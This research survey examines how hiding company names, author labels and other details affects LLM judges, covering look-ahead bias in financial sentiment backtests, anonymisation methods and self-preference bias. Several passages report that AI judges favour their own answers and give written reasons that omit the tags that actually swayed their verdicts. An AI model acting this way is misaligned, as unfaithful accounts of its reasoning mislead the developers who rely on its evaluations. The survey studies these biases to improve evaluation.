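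Masking the names would also prevent the judge from noticing when a reference is wrong or out of date. This matters if the developer wants to find errors in the data, but that is a separate criterion, and a judge that can see the names could check the references in advance.

### Telling a judge to disregard what it knows

Lee and colleagues also tried to solve the problem with instructions. They warned GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to use only the reference and the question. In other versions, they added solved examples with false references or asked GPT-4o to reason in writing first. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when a random false answer replaced the reference.

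| Prompt | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Told to use only the reference | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Solved examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Written reasoning | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 |

The instruction reduced the loss by 30% to 40%, which is useful but leaves most of it in place. Solved examples made little difference.

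Written reasoning made the loss larger on three of the four datasets, although it had reduced belief bias on syllogisms. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o was right with the standard prompt and wrong after reasoning. In all 50, it had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. Reasoning let the judge recall the true answer and argue for it. But when the false references were plausible, written reasoning reduced the loss on every dataset, for example from 13.0 points to 8.1 on NQ-Open.

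Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, received these extra prompts. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets with the standard prompt, so neither an instruction nor a mask would help a newer judge much on this task.

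## Scoring financial news with the company names removed

Investors use language models to rate news as good or bad for a company. The model has no reference answer to compare against, so it can use only the news and whatever it learned about the company in training. Researchers usually check the ratings with a backtest, in which they have the model rate old news and see whether trading on the ratings would have made money. If the model's training text covers the days after the news, it may include what happened to the company.

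### Look-ahead bias and the distraction effect

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, carried out what *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) describes as one of the earliest systematic studies of the problem. They give the example of a headline announcing that Google will publish its results for the third quarter of 2019 the next day. The headline is neither good nor bad news, but a model could misread it in two ways:

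- It may remember that the results were poor and call the headline bad news. This is *look-ahead bias*, the use of specific knowledge about what happened straight after the news.
- It may remember only that Google did well in 2019 and call the headline good news. This is the *distraction effect*, in which general knowledge of a company changes how the model reads one headline.

Look-ahead bias inflates a backtest's results beyond what any real trader could have achieved. The distraction effect can raise or lower the results, and it also applies to news published after the model's training.

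Let D be the model's performance with the names minus its performance without them. Then

D = L + K,

where L is the gain from look-ahead bias and K is the effect of everything else the names contribute. L can't be negative, because knowing the next day's price change can only help a one-day trade. K can have either sign. For news from after the training period, L is zero, so D measures K alone.

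### Finding and replacing the names

Glasserman and Lin used GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021, and two sets of headlines from 2015 to 2022. They scraped the first set from the web, collecting 129,431 headlines about 6,723 companies. The second set has 181,908 headlines from Thomson Reuters about 678 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms.

The program that removed the names took each company's official name, dropped endings such as "Inc", and compared the result with every stretch of the headline that was no longer than the name. It replaced close matches with "Blahblahblah", which caught short forms such as "Costco" for Costco Wholesale Corporation. The program also searched for initials, such as "GE", and for up to 20 of the company's products and services listed in a Google database, because a headline about a new iPhone identifies Apple without naming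 it.

The program changed 100,401 of the scraped headlines (78%) and 180,237 of those from Thomson Reuters (99%). The rest did not mention the company directly, so they went to GPT-3.5 unchanged. Some clues to the company's identity remained. In one headline, the program replaced "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left "Halo Infinite", the name of a Microsoft game.

### The trading test

GPT-3.5 classified each headline, with and without the company names, as good, bad or uncertain news for the company's share price in the short term. A simulated trader then bought shares of companies with good news, bet against those with bad news, and closed every position after a day. The table shows the average daily return in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the names made no difference.

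| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names replaced | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped | during training | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | during training | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Scraped | after training | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | after training | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

During the training period, the trader did better without the names, by 5.89 basis points a day in the first set and 3.10 in the second, so D was negative in both. (The paper gives the second gap as 4.37, but that is the difference between the standard deviations.) Since L can't be negative, K must have been at least as negative as D. Glasserman and Lin conclude that GPT-3.5's general knowledge of the companies hurt returns more than any look-ahead bias helped them.

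After the training period, the gap has opposite signs in the two sets and isn't significant at the 5% level in either. Glasserman and Lin suggest that the names do more harm for large companies, which appeared more often in GPT-3.5's training data. That would fit the Thomson Reuters result, but the evidence is weak.

Their breakdown of the Thomson Reuters headlines helps explain why the names lowered returns during the training period. On about 10% of headlines, GPT-3.5 judged the news good or bad when it saw the company name and was uncertain when it didn't. Those verdicts were right for 5.17% of all headlines, with an average gain of 141 basis points, and wrong for 4.99%, with an average loss of 138. They were little better than chance, and masking the names removed them. After the training period, such verdicts were right for 4.62% of headlines and wrong for 2.66%. The names seem to have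 helped in that period, which is hard to reconcile with the higher trading return without them.

One headline reported that the drug company Pfizer would buy its rival Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 called this bad news for Allergan when the headline included Allergan's name, but good news when the name was replaced. Allergan's shares rose by 6%, then fell when the deal collapsed six months later. Glasserman and Lin suspect that GPT-3.5's answer was influenced by the collapse, which would have been irrelevant to a one-day trade. GPT-3.5 cited debt and the difficulty of combining the companies, so its explanation doesn't show whether they are right.

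### What disappears along with the name

A company's name can also help a reader interpret the news correctly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of an annual income of $10 million, which would be a disaster for Apple but a triumph for a company that had never made a profit. Similarly, layoffs may be a sensible saving at a healthy firm and a sign of collapse at one already in distress. If the program replaces the names, the two layoff announcements become the same text.

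Wu and colleagues have since revised the paper, and its main test now concerns credit ratings. They collected 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with analysts and investors. GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company within 12 months. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the data could not have included the outcomes. Any loss of accuracy from masking therefore had to come from the information it removed.

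Wu and colleagues masked the text in two ways. In the first, a standard program for recognising names, dates and amounts replaced each one with a numbered label such as ORG_1. In the second, GPT-4o-mini masked the text and paraphrased it where necessary. They also tried versions of the first method that left one type of detail visible.

The table shows how many percentage points more likely a downgrade was when the model's estimate was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for the company's size, debts and other financial measures. A larger number means a more informative estimate.

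| What the model read | Rise in downgrade probability |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 6.1 |
| Only numbers and dates left visible | 5.8 |
| Only names of companies, people and groups left visible | 5.8 |
| Only other details, such as products and events, left visible | 5.1 |
| Only places left visible | 4.9 |
| All details replaced with labels | 4.7 |
| Masked and paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini | 4.9 |

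When Wu and colleagues put the original and masked estimates into the same regression, the original still predicted downgrades and the masked estimate added no detectable predictive power. Two other models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, showed broadly the same pattern. K was therefore positive here, the opposite of what Glasserman and Lin found during GPT-3.5's training period.

Wu and colleagues tested for look-ahead bias by adding calls from the year before the cutoff. If the model had remembered actual downgrades, its estimates from the original transcripts should have been more informative for that year. They were not, even when the researchers shortened the forecast to three months so that more of the outcomes fell within the training period.

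Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to score ten factors that S&P considers, such as a company's debts and competitive position, and to support each score with a quotation. Masking barely changed the number of quotations but often changed which passages the model chose. For competitive position, the model chose only 34% of the original quotations again under the first mask and 30% under the second. The average risk score also rose for most factors, and the model sometimes scored a factor differently even when it quoted the same passage. Wu and colleagues calculate that reading the same passage differently accounts for about 59% of the lost predictive power, and choosing different passages accounts for the other 41%.

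Wu and colleagues conclude that a drop in performance after masking does not show that the mask removed look-ahead bias. The same problem arises with anonymised database records, where a lower score could mean that the judge lost either a shortcut or real evidence. Testing on news from after the training cutoff can distinguish these explanations, because there is no look-ahead bias for the mask to remove.

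### The case for masking

These masks hid much more than company names. When numbers and dates were left visible but every company and person was still hidden, the estimates were nearly as informative as those from the original transcripts (5.8 against 6.1). This suggests that most of the loss is avoidable. However, the visible numbers might have let the model recognise some companies, and Wu and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

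Removing company names also seems to do less harm with headlines. Wu and colleagues tested 52,716 headlines and found only a modest loss when the model's rating was used alone, and no visible difference in how much of the variation in returns the rating explained.

Supporters can also point to entity neutering, which William Mullins of UC San Diego presented in a talk at the Universidad de Chile. One language model masks and paraphrases an article until a second model can no longer recognise the company. In a sample of more than 500,000 financial news articles, ratings of the original and neutered versions agreed over 90% of the time when the second model could not identify the company. The two sets of ratings predicted returns about equally well.

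In Wu and colleagues' data, the original and masked estimates had a correlation of 0.91, but the masked ones were still less informative. The abstract of the talk treats the difference in predictive power as an upper limit on look-ahead bias, which is correct only if K is zero or positive. If the names also distract the model, as they seem to have done with GPT-3.5, the two effects partly cancel and the difference understates the bias.

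The strongest defence of masking depends on the criterion being judged. Part of what Wu and colleagues call information loss is the loss of access to the model's own knowledge of the company, which helps predict a downgrade. But a judge asked only whether an article's wording is optimistic should not use that knowledge. For that question, a lower correlation with later events might mean that the mask is working.

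Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, tested a criterion of this kind. They gave a language model 41,640 reports by stock analysts and asked ten questions about each, such as whether the analyst expected profits to grow. The model had to score the analyst's stated view, support each score with evidence from the report, and avoid forming its own opinion of the company. Kim and Lim then used the ten scores to tell whether the analyst had raised or cut their predicted share price. The AUROC was 0.860 both with and without the company's name.

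Masking the name neither helped nor hurt by this measure. Individual scores may have changed in ways that cancelled out, and the model may still have recognised some companies. For example, the masked version of a report on the chipmaker NVIDIA mentioned GTC, the company's conference.

Researchers can also leave the text intact and suppress the model's knowledge instead. Merchant and Levy, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust a large model's output probabilities using two smaller models, one trained on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep. This requires access to the large model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

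### Placeholders, paraphrase and swapped details

Hiding a company's name often isn't enough, because other details can together identify it. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) gives the example of an earnings call by the chipmaker AMD. Even with the names of the company and its executives removed, many language models can identify AMD from the announcement that its Financial Analyst Day will be on May 6 in New York. The table shows three ways to hide such details. The first two are illustrations, and the third is the paper's own example.

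| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Financial Analyst Day, May 6, New York |
| Placeholders | EVENT_1, DATE_1, PLACE_1 |
| Paraphrase | a spring meeting for analysts in a large city |
| Swapped details | Financial Analyst Day, late March, Texas |

**Placeholders** are the simplest to check because they leave the rest of the text unchanged. Numbered placeholders also distinguish one company from another, which Glasserman and Lin's single string does not. But placeholders often fail to hide the company. After the standard program had replaced all the details in Wu and colleagues' transcripts, GPT-4o-mini could still name 67% of the companies. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) replaces tickers and company names in a trading prompt but leaves the date and a summary of recent prices, which might be enough for a model to recognise a famous share.

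Paraphrasing hides companies' identities better than placeholders alone. Wu and colleagues' second procedure masks a transcript and tests whether a model can identify it. If the model can, the procedure paraphrases the transcript and tests it again, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o-mini could then name only 9% of the companies, and the estimates were no less informative than with placeholders alone (4.9 against 4.7). Paraphrasing is risky for most judges, though, because it can repair a badly written argument or change a qualification that the criterion depends on, and it makes the original wording impossible to judge.

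**Swapping** exchanges details between similar passages about different companies. Greve and Sablica first replace direct identifiers, such as company and executive names, with placeholders. They then divide the transcripts into passages, use an embedding model to find pairs with similar meanings, and exchange some details of the same type, such as a date for a date. Each date or place is still as common in the whole collection, but the swapped ones no longer appear alongside the details that identified the company.

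The user can choose how much to swap. Greve and Sablica estimate the risk of identification from the number of passages with a unique combination of details. They weigh this risk against a measure of how much the swaps distort the text's meaning. In their tests, swapping made it much harder for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the company. They assume that writing style doesn't reveal the company, which is more plausible for scripted company announcements than for most other text.

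Swapped text reads naturally, but some of it is false. This may not matter to researchers who study averages over thousands of transcripts. But a judge that checks one text for accuracy or consistency could mark it down for a contradiction that the masking program created. Swapping in another real company's name would also introduce that company's reputation.

### Masked inputs on 11 benchmarks

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how much masking hurts performance on a much wider range of tasks. They gave five models 6,210 questions from 11 benchmarks, both with the original details and with numbered placeholders instead. For example, they replaced London with a label for "location 1" throughout a question. Their program put the original names back into each answer before scoring it.

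The table shows six of the benchmarks, with the published scores averaged over the five models. A perfect score is 1.

| Benchmark | Task | Different names per question | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | answering from retrieved documents | 35.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic and professional questions | 4.8 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| MedQA | medical exam questions | 2.3 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
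| EQ-Bench | understanding emotions | 2.8 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| MUSR | multi-step reasoning about stories | 8.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 7.7 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the drop in score on a benchmark and the number of names or the length of the text. For example, RGB questions mention names and other details about 79 times on average and MUSR questions about 67 times, but hiding them lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.80 to 0.32 on RGB and left it at 0.70 on MUSR.

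How a task uses the names matters more. In MUSR, which includes murder mysteries, the characters are invented and the story contains everything the model needs to know about them. The names only distinguish the characters, and numbered placeholders do that just as well. GPT-4o mini scored 0.58 on MUSR when Deußer and colleagues gave all names of the same type one label, and 0.52 when they replaced every name with the same marker.

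In RGB, the model has to connect the names in a question with those in several documents, and the answer is often a name or a date. Deußer and colleagues think that abstract labels disrupt this. Masking errors may also have contributed. Their program finds just over 91% of the details it should mask, so it may have masked some names in a question but missed them in the documents.

Other questions depend on facts about the named thing that the text leaves out. In a masked science question about solar eclipses, the Moon blocks "location 1" from "location 2", and a model that had answered the original correctly chose the wrong option. The labels were consistent, but the question can't be answered without knowing which location is the Sun. A judge has the same problem if it has to say whether a headline about layoffs at an unnamed company is good news.

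Higher scores after masking are not always improvements. Deußer and colleagues suggest that the gain on TruthfulQA comes from removing names that trigger false associations, though GPT-4o mini's score fell slightly. On one MedQA question, the program replaced three of the four options with labels. The model then switched from a wrong option to one the program counted as correct, which Deußer and colleagues attribute to coincidence.

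All five models lost a similar share of their original scores when the names were removed, between 8% and 11%. The study concludes that more capable models depend more on names because it compares losses in points, which averaged 6.9 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.3 for the much weaker Teuken-7B. But a model that scores close to zero can't lose many points. All five models are several generations old, and the study doesn't show how current models would perform. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymised made no difference.

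Replacing details with placeholders can hide how they relate, even when the task does not depend on the exact details. In one economics question, the euro rises from $1.36 to $1.40, and the model has to say what happened to it. When the amounts were replaced by "monetary value 1" and "monetary value 2", the model answered that the euro had fallen. Labels such as LOWER_PRICE and HIGHER_PRICE would have hidden the amounts but kept their order, which the answer depends on. Financial news contains many such comparisons, so a program that masks amounts as well as names needs to preserve the order of the amounts.

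## Hiding who wrote an answer

An author's name is easier to hide than a company's. It usually appears outside the answer, in a byline, a filename or a line of the prompt, so a program can delete it without changing the answer. But the answer can still reveal who wrote it, just as the instructions in a plan can reveal a masked tool. This matters because LLM judges often grade answers that the same model wrote, and many show *self-preference*, a tendency to favour their own answers.

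### Tags that change the verdict

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two human-written texts. The texts were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench benchmark. The prompt included a one-sentence tag about each text, such as that an expert wrote it or that it dates from 1950. The researchers then swapped the two tags and asked again.

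When the first answer was tagged "new" (2025) and the second "old" (1950), GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time. When the tags were swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. The texts were the same, so swapping the tags changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. The true number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The table shows this difference, in percentage points, for each pair of tags.

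| Tags | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New over old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert over unknown source | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| LLM over unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A difference of 4 points is a net change of only four verdicts, which could be chance. The larger differences are harder to dismiss. However, some tags could be fair evidence about a factual answer, though not about the quality of a story. An explanation from 1950 may be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right about something the judge can't check.

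*The Judge Who Never Admits*, by some of the same researchers, extended the test to six judges and to tags about the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. These are some of the results for stories:

| Judge | New over old | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
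| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

Tags for gender and ethnicity made little difference. They moved verdicts by at most 8 points, in no consistent direction.

### What the judges gave as their reasons

Every judge also wrote a short reason for its choice. In *The Silent Judge*, none of these reasons mentioned a tag, in any condition. The judges said they preferred the clearer, more fluent or more complete text. In the later study, the six judges hardly ever mentioned the tags on stories. The highest rate was 13%, for Qwen3 235B with the education tags. Those tags moved its verdicts by 74 points.

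Some judges mentioned the tags on factual answers much more often, but this did not make them less biased. Qwen3 235B referred to the dates in 57% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, yet the dates moved their verdicts by 32 and 37 points. The same two judges referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% and 25% of their reasons, but it moved their verdicts by −3 and 0 points. Whether a judge mentions a tag is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the tag influenced its verdict.

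There are two likely explanations for why the judges didn't mention the tag. The prompt listed the verdict before the reason, so the judges probably chose first and justified the choice afterwards. Any two answers also have real differences that a judge can cite. If one is slightly clearer and the other is slightly more complete, the judge can truthfully cite whichever quality supports its choice, even if the tag determined that choice.

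A developer can't conclude that hiding the author is unnecessary just because the judge's reasons don't mention the author. The developer can detect a tag's influence only by comparing how the judge responds to the same text with different tags, and each set of reasons covers only one of those responses.

### Names on newer judges

The judges in those two studies are several generations old. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested three models from late 2026 on four texts by Popov, including an exam answer and a book excerpt. The prompt gave each text a filename, such as `Document_from_Claude.md`, `Document_from_Sergey.md` or plain `Document.md`. Each judge scored the writing from 0 to 10, 152 times for each combination of text and filename.

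The filename had a small effect on average. Compared with a human name or no name, an LLM's name lowered the score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The effects on individual texts were larger. Sonnet scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename mentioned Claude than when it mentioned a rival, but scored the book excerpt 0.56 points lower. These shifts are substantial because all scores in the experiment fell between 2.5 and 6.8. Popov estimates that about 20% of the filename's influence on Sonnet was the same for every text, compared with about 60% for the other two judges.

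This variation is a good reason to remove names. Deleting the name removes the bias, whereas adding a fixed amount to the scores can't correct a bias whose direction varies, as with scrambled plans.

Popov typed the filename into the prompt. In a small check with one text and one judge family, uploading the file instead changed both the scores and the effect of the name, so a developer needs to test with the same input method as the real system.

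ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to state how its authors used AI. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues took 150 of these papers, replaced only that statement, and had six AI reviewers rate the edited papers from 0 to 10.

No reviewer's ratings changed significantly when the statement said that AI had helped with writing, code or research. But all six gave lower ratings when it said that AI had done all the work. The average drop ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points. The largest drop came from Gemini 3.8 Flash when it gave a rating straight away. When it wrote a review first, its ratings dropped by only 0.51 points.

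Three reviewers also gave lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision. Those drops were half a point or less, but they could still change whether a paper was accepted. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one reviewer's rating. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, changing the statement on one accepted paper made its rejection 8 to 18 percentage points more likely than simply reviewing it again.

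They suggest that conferences collect the statement but don't show it to the AI reviewer. One objection is that readers may reasonably trust experiments less if no person checked them. The statement about an AI author was also the only one on AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility for the content. The statement may therefore be evidence when the reviewer is judging whether to believe results it can't verify, though it is irrelevant to how clearly the paper presents its results.

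### "Your own" and "another language model"

A judge that favours answers labelled "Claude" may do so because of Claude's reputation or because the judge is itself Claude. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by never naming a model. They also removed writing style from the comparison.

Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. Each ingredient was a ready-made sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style, so the models could not be identified by their wording. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by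 chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than the others' selections. Much of this difference was deserved. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored its own selections 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. Once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, self-preference averaged 0.18 points. When they also left out two judges that gave almost everything the same two scores, the average fell to 0.003 points.

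Even with that average, some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down. Another version of the analysis, which kept all ten judges, also found no significant self-preference overall, but the judges varied widely around the average.

Chae and colleagues then told the judge that a selection was its own or that it came from another language model. Half of these labels were false. The table shows the average scores.

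| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true. This difference between the columns is the main finding. The two rows should be close in any case, because the researchers matched the selections on the scores the judge gave them without labels.

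Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the "others". Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for both, but by less for its "own".

To see whether this happens with ordinary prose, the researchers had the ten models write 90 research proposals and used a separate model to even out the style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Leaving out the label would have prevented the shift for both selections and proposals.

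### Self-preference with the names hidden

Most answers reveal much more about their author than a list of ready-made sentences does. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then judged the answers, ranking all eight answers to a question from best to worst. The answers were shown in random order and without names.

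A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. To allow for this, Ansari and colleagues compare the rank a judge gives its own answer with the ranks the other judges give that same answer:

D = r̄ − r,

where r is the rank from the answer's own judge and r̄ is the average rank from the other seven. First place is rank 1, so a positive D means that the judge favours its own answer. If a judge places its answer second and the others place it 3.24 on average, D is 1.24. A strong answer gets good ranks from everyone, so its quality cancels out.

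For 200 of the questions, the judges ranked the same answers again with the authors' names visible.

| Judge | D with names hidden | D with names shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.26 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.22 | 0.16 |
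| Average | 1.240 | 1.146 |

Every judge favoured its own answers when the names were hidden, by an average of 1.240 places out of a possible seven. Showing the names reduced this by 0.094 places (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148). The reduction is too consistent across the panel to be due to chance alone, but among individual judges only Claude Opus 5's was significant after correction for multiple tests.

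The measure can understate the bias of a judge whose answers are very good. The published figures imply that the other judges gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its D could not be much higher than 1.0. Its D was almost that high, because it ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers. The other judges ranked the GPT models' answers lower, so a higher D was possible for those models.

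Hiding the names failed to remove self-preference because the judges could still see everything else about an answer, including its phrasing, layout, order of arguments and recommended treatment. Telling the judges not to work out which model wrote which answer didn't prevent the bias either. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the judges respond to style, formatting and ways of reasoning, but their experiment does not separate the effects of these.

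A famous name could still help an answer with every judge, because the experiment tests only whether names add to self-preference. If seeing "Claude Opus 5" made all eight judges rank an answer one place higher, r and r̄ would both fall by one and D would stay the same.

Doctors have not yet checked the rankings, so a judge that disagrees with the rest of the panel about its own answer may sometimes be right.

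### Disguising the wording

If judges favour answers whose style they recognise, changing the style should reduce this bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and explained why. A judge then saw its own answer next to another model's and had to say which was correct.

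They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Choosing its own answer in such a case is *harmful self-preference*, because the answer's quality can't justify the choice. A separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows how often four of the nine judges picked the correct answer before and after the change.

| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
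|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Two words measurably reduced the problem, but most of it remained. Three of these judges still picked their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

The synonyms might have worked by making the judge's own answer worse. To check, Mahbub and Feng showed the same altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair, and those judges' preferences changed much less. They also paid 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the change, and the people showed no preference for either version.

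Making a judge less likely to favor its own answer improves accuracy when that answer is wrong but reduces it when the answer is right. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, with changes ranging from a gain of 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a loss of 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3. The method altered only the judge's answer. Mahbub and Feng did not test having a program replace words in both answers, as a developer would if the mask had to treat them equally.

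For a more thorough disguise, the judge then rewrote the other model's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. Judges identified their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often, even though they should have had no stylistic reason to prefer their own.

Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that a judge can recognise its own answer by content as well as style. When the two answers match in style, the judge picks the one it agrees with, which is usually the one it gave earlier. They call this *shared belief*. A judge may also weaken an argument it disagrees with while rewriting it, which would strengthen its preference for its own answer.

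To set the two influences against each other, they swapped the explanations attached to the judge's choice of option and the other model's choice. Three stronger judges became more likely to choose the other model's correct option when it came with their own explanation. For these judges, familiar reasoning could outweigh their original opinion. The weaker judges tended to show the opposite effect.

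It is less certain that recognition causes the preference. The two had a correlation of 0.63 across 6,669 of the harmful cases, but a judge that rates an answer as correct may both label it as its own and prefer it, without recognising it. Mistral Small 24B correctly identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time, yet it showed the strongest harmful self-preference of the four judges in the table.

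An experiment on code raises the same doubt. A separate model rewrote the judge's incorrect programs in a different style without changing their output. After the rewriting, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in comparing its own programs with GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 23% to 55%, but it still recognised its own programs about 14% of the time. The gain can't have come from reduced recognition. However, these percentages seem to come from only about 22 programs, so they are weak evidence.

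### How much of the effect is an artefact

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself at all. It got the question wrong, so it may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones on that question, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. For each question, they calculated

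Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer),

where the correct answer it competes against is the same both times. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that a panel of other models considered the answer worse.

Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 45% of the time. Only 5 percentage points of the 50% are then self-preference.

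They reran the experiments from four earlier papers in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the judge had not written the wrong answer, which leaves 10.4%. In half of the experiments, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant.

The judges differed widely. Some preferred other models' wrong answers to their own, which lowers the average. But Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 62.0% of the time on a set of academic questions, and 19.3 points of that remained after the comparison. More of the effect generally remained in larger models, so the strongest judges may need the most attention.

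One of the four papers was Mahbub and Feng's. Roytburg and colleagues retested three judges on its reading questions, and the table shows the results for those judges.

| Judge | Picked its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |

Only Llama 4 Scout, the strongest of the three, favoured its own mistakes over other models'. The retest did not include DeepSeek-V3, which had shown marked harmful self-preference in the original study.

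This criticism applies more to the size of the bias than to the effect of the synonyms. Mahbub and Feng compared the same judge on the same questions before and after the change, so difficulty can't explain why the judge's choices changed, or why judges that had written neither answer were less affected.

The check also defines self-preference narrowly. If two models make the same mistake and the judge approves both answers because it makes that mistake too, Δ is zero. But in the medical study, a judge gets a high D if it writes an answer based on its own unusual view and then ranks that answer first. Some of the 1.240 places may therefore reflect disagreements about medicine rather than a preference for the judge's own work as such. Ansari and colleagues did not include a comparison like Roytburg and colleagues' to separate the two.

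### Labels and texts compared on the same judges

Popov's second experiment measured the influence of the label and the text together. The three model families wrote 90 texts from 30 briefs, and the same three judges scored them under different filenames. The first column of results shows how much higher a judge scored its own family's texts under a neutral filename than its usual strictness and the writer's usual quality would predict. The second shows how much higher the judge scored those texts when the filename mentioned its own family instead of a rival.

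| Judge | Effect of the text, no name shown | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

For all three judges, the text had a larger effect than the name. A neutral filename would remove only the effect of the name (second column), not the effect of the text (first column). Sonnet would still tend to mark down its own family's writing.

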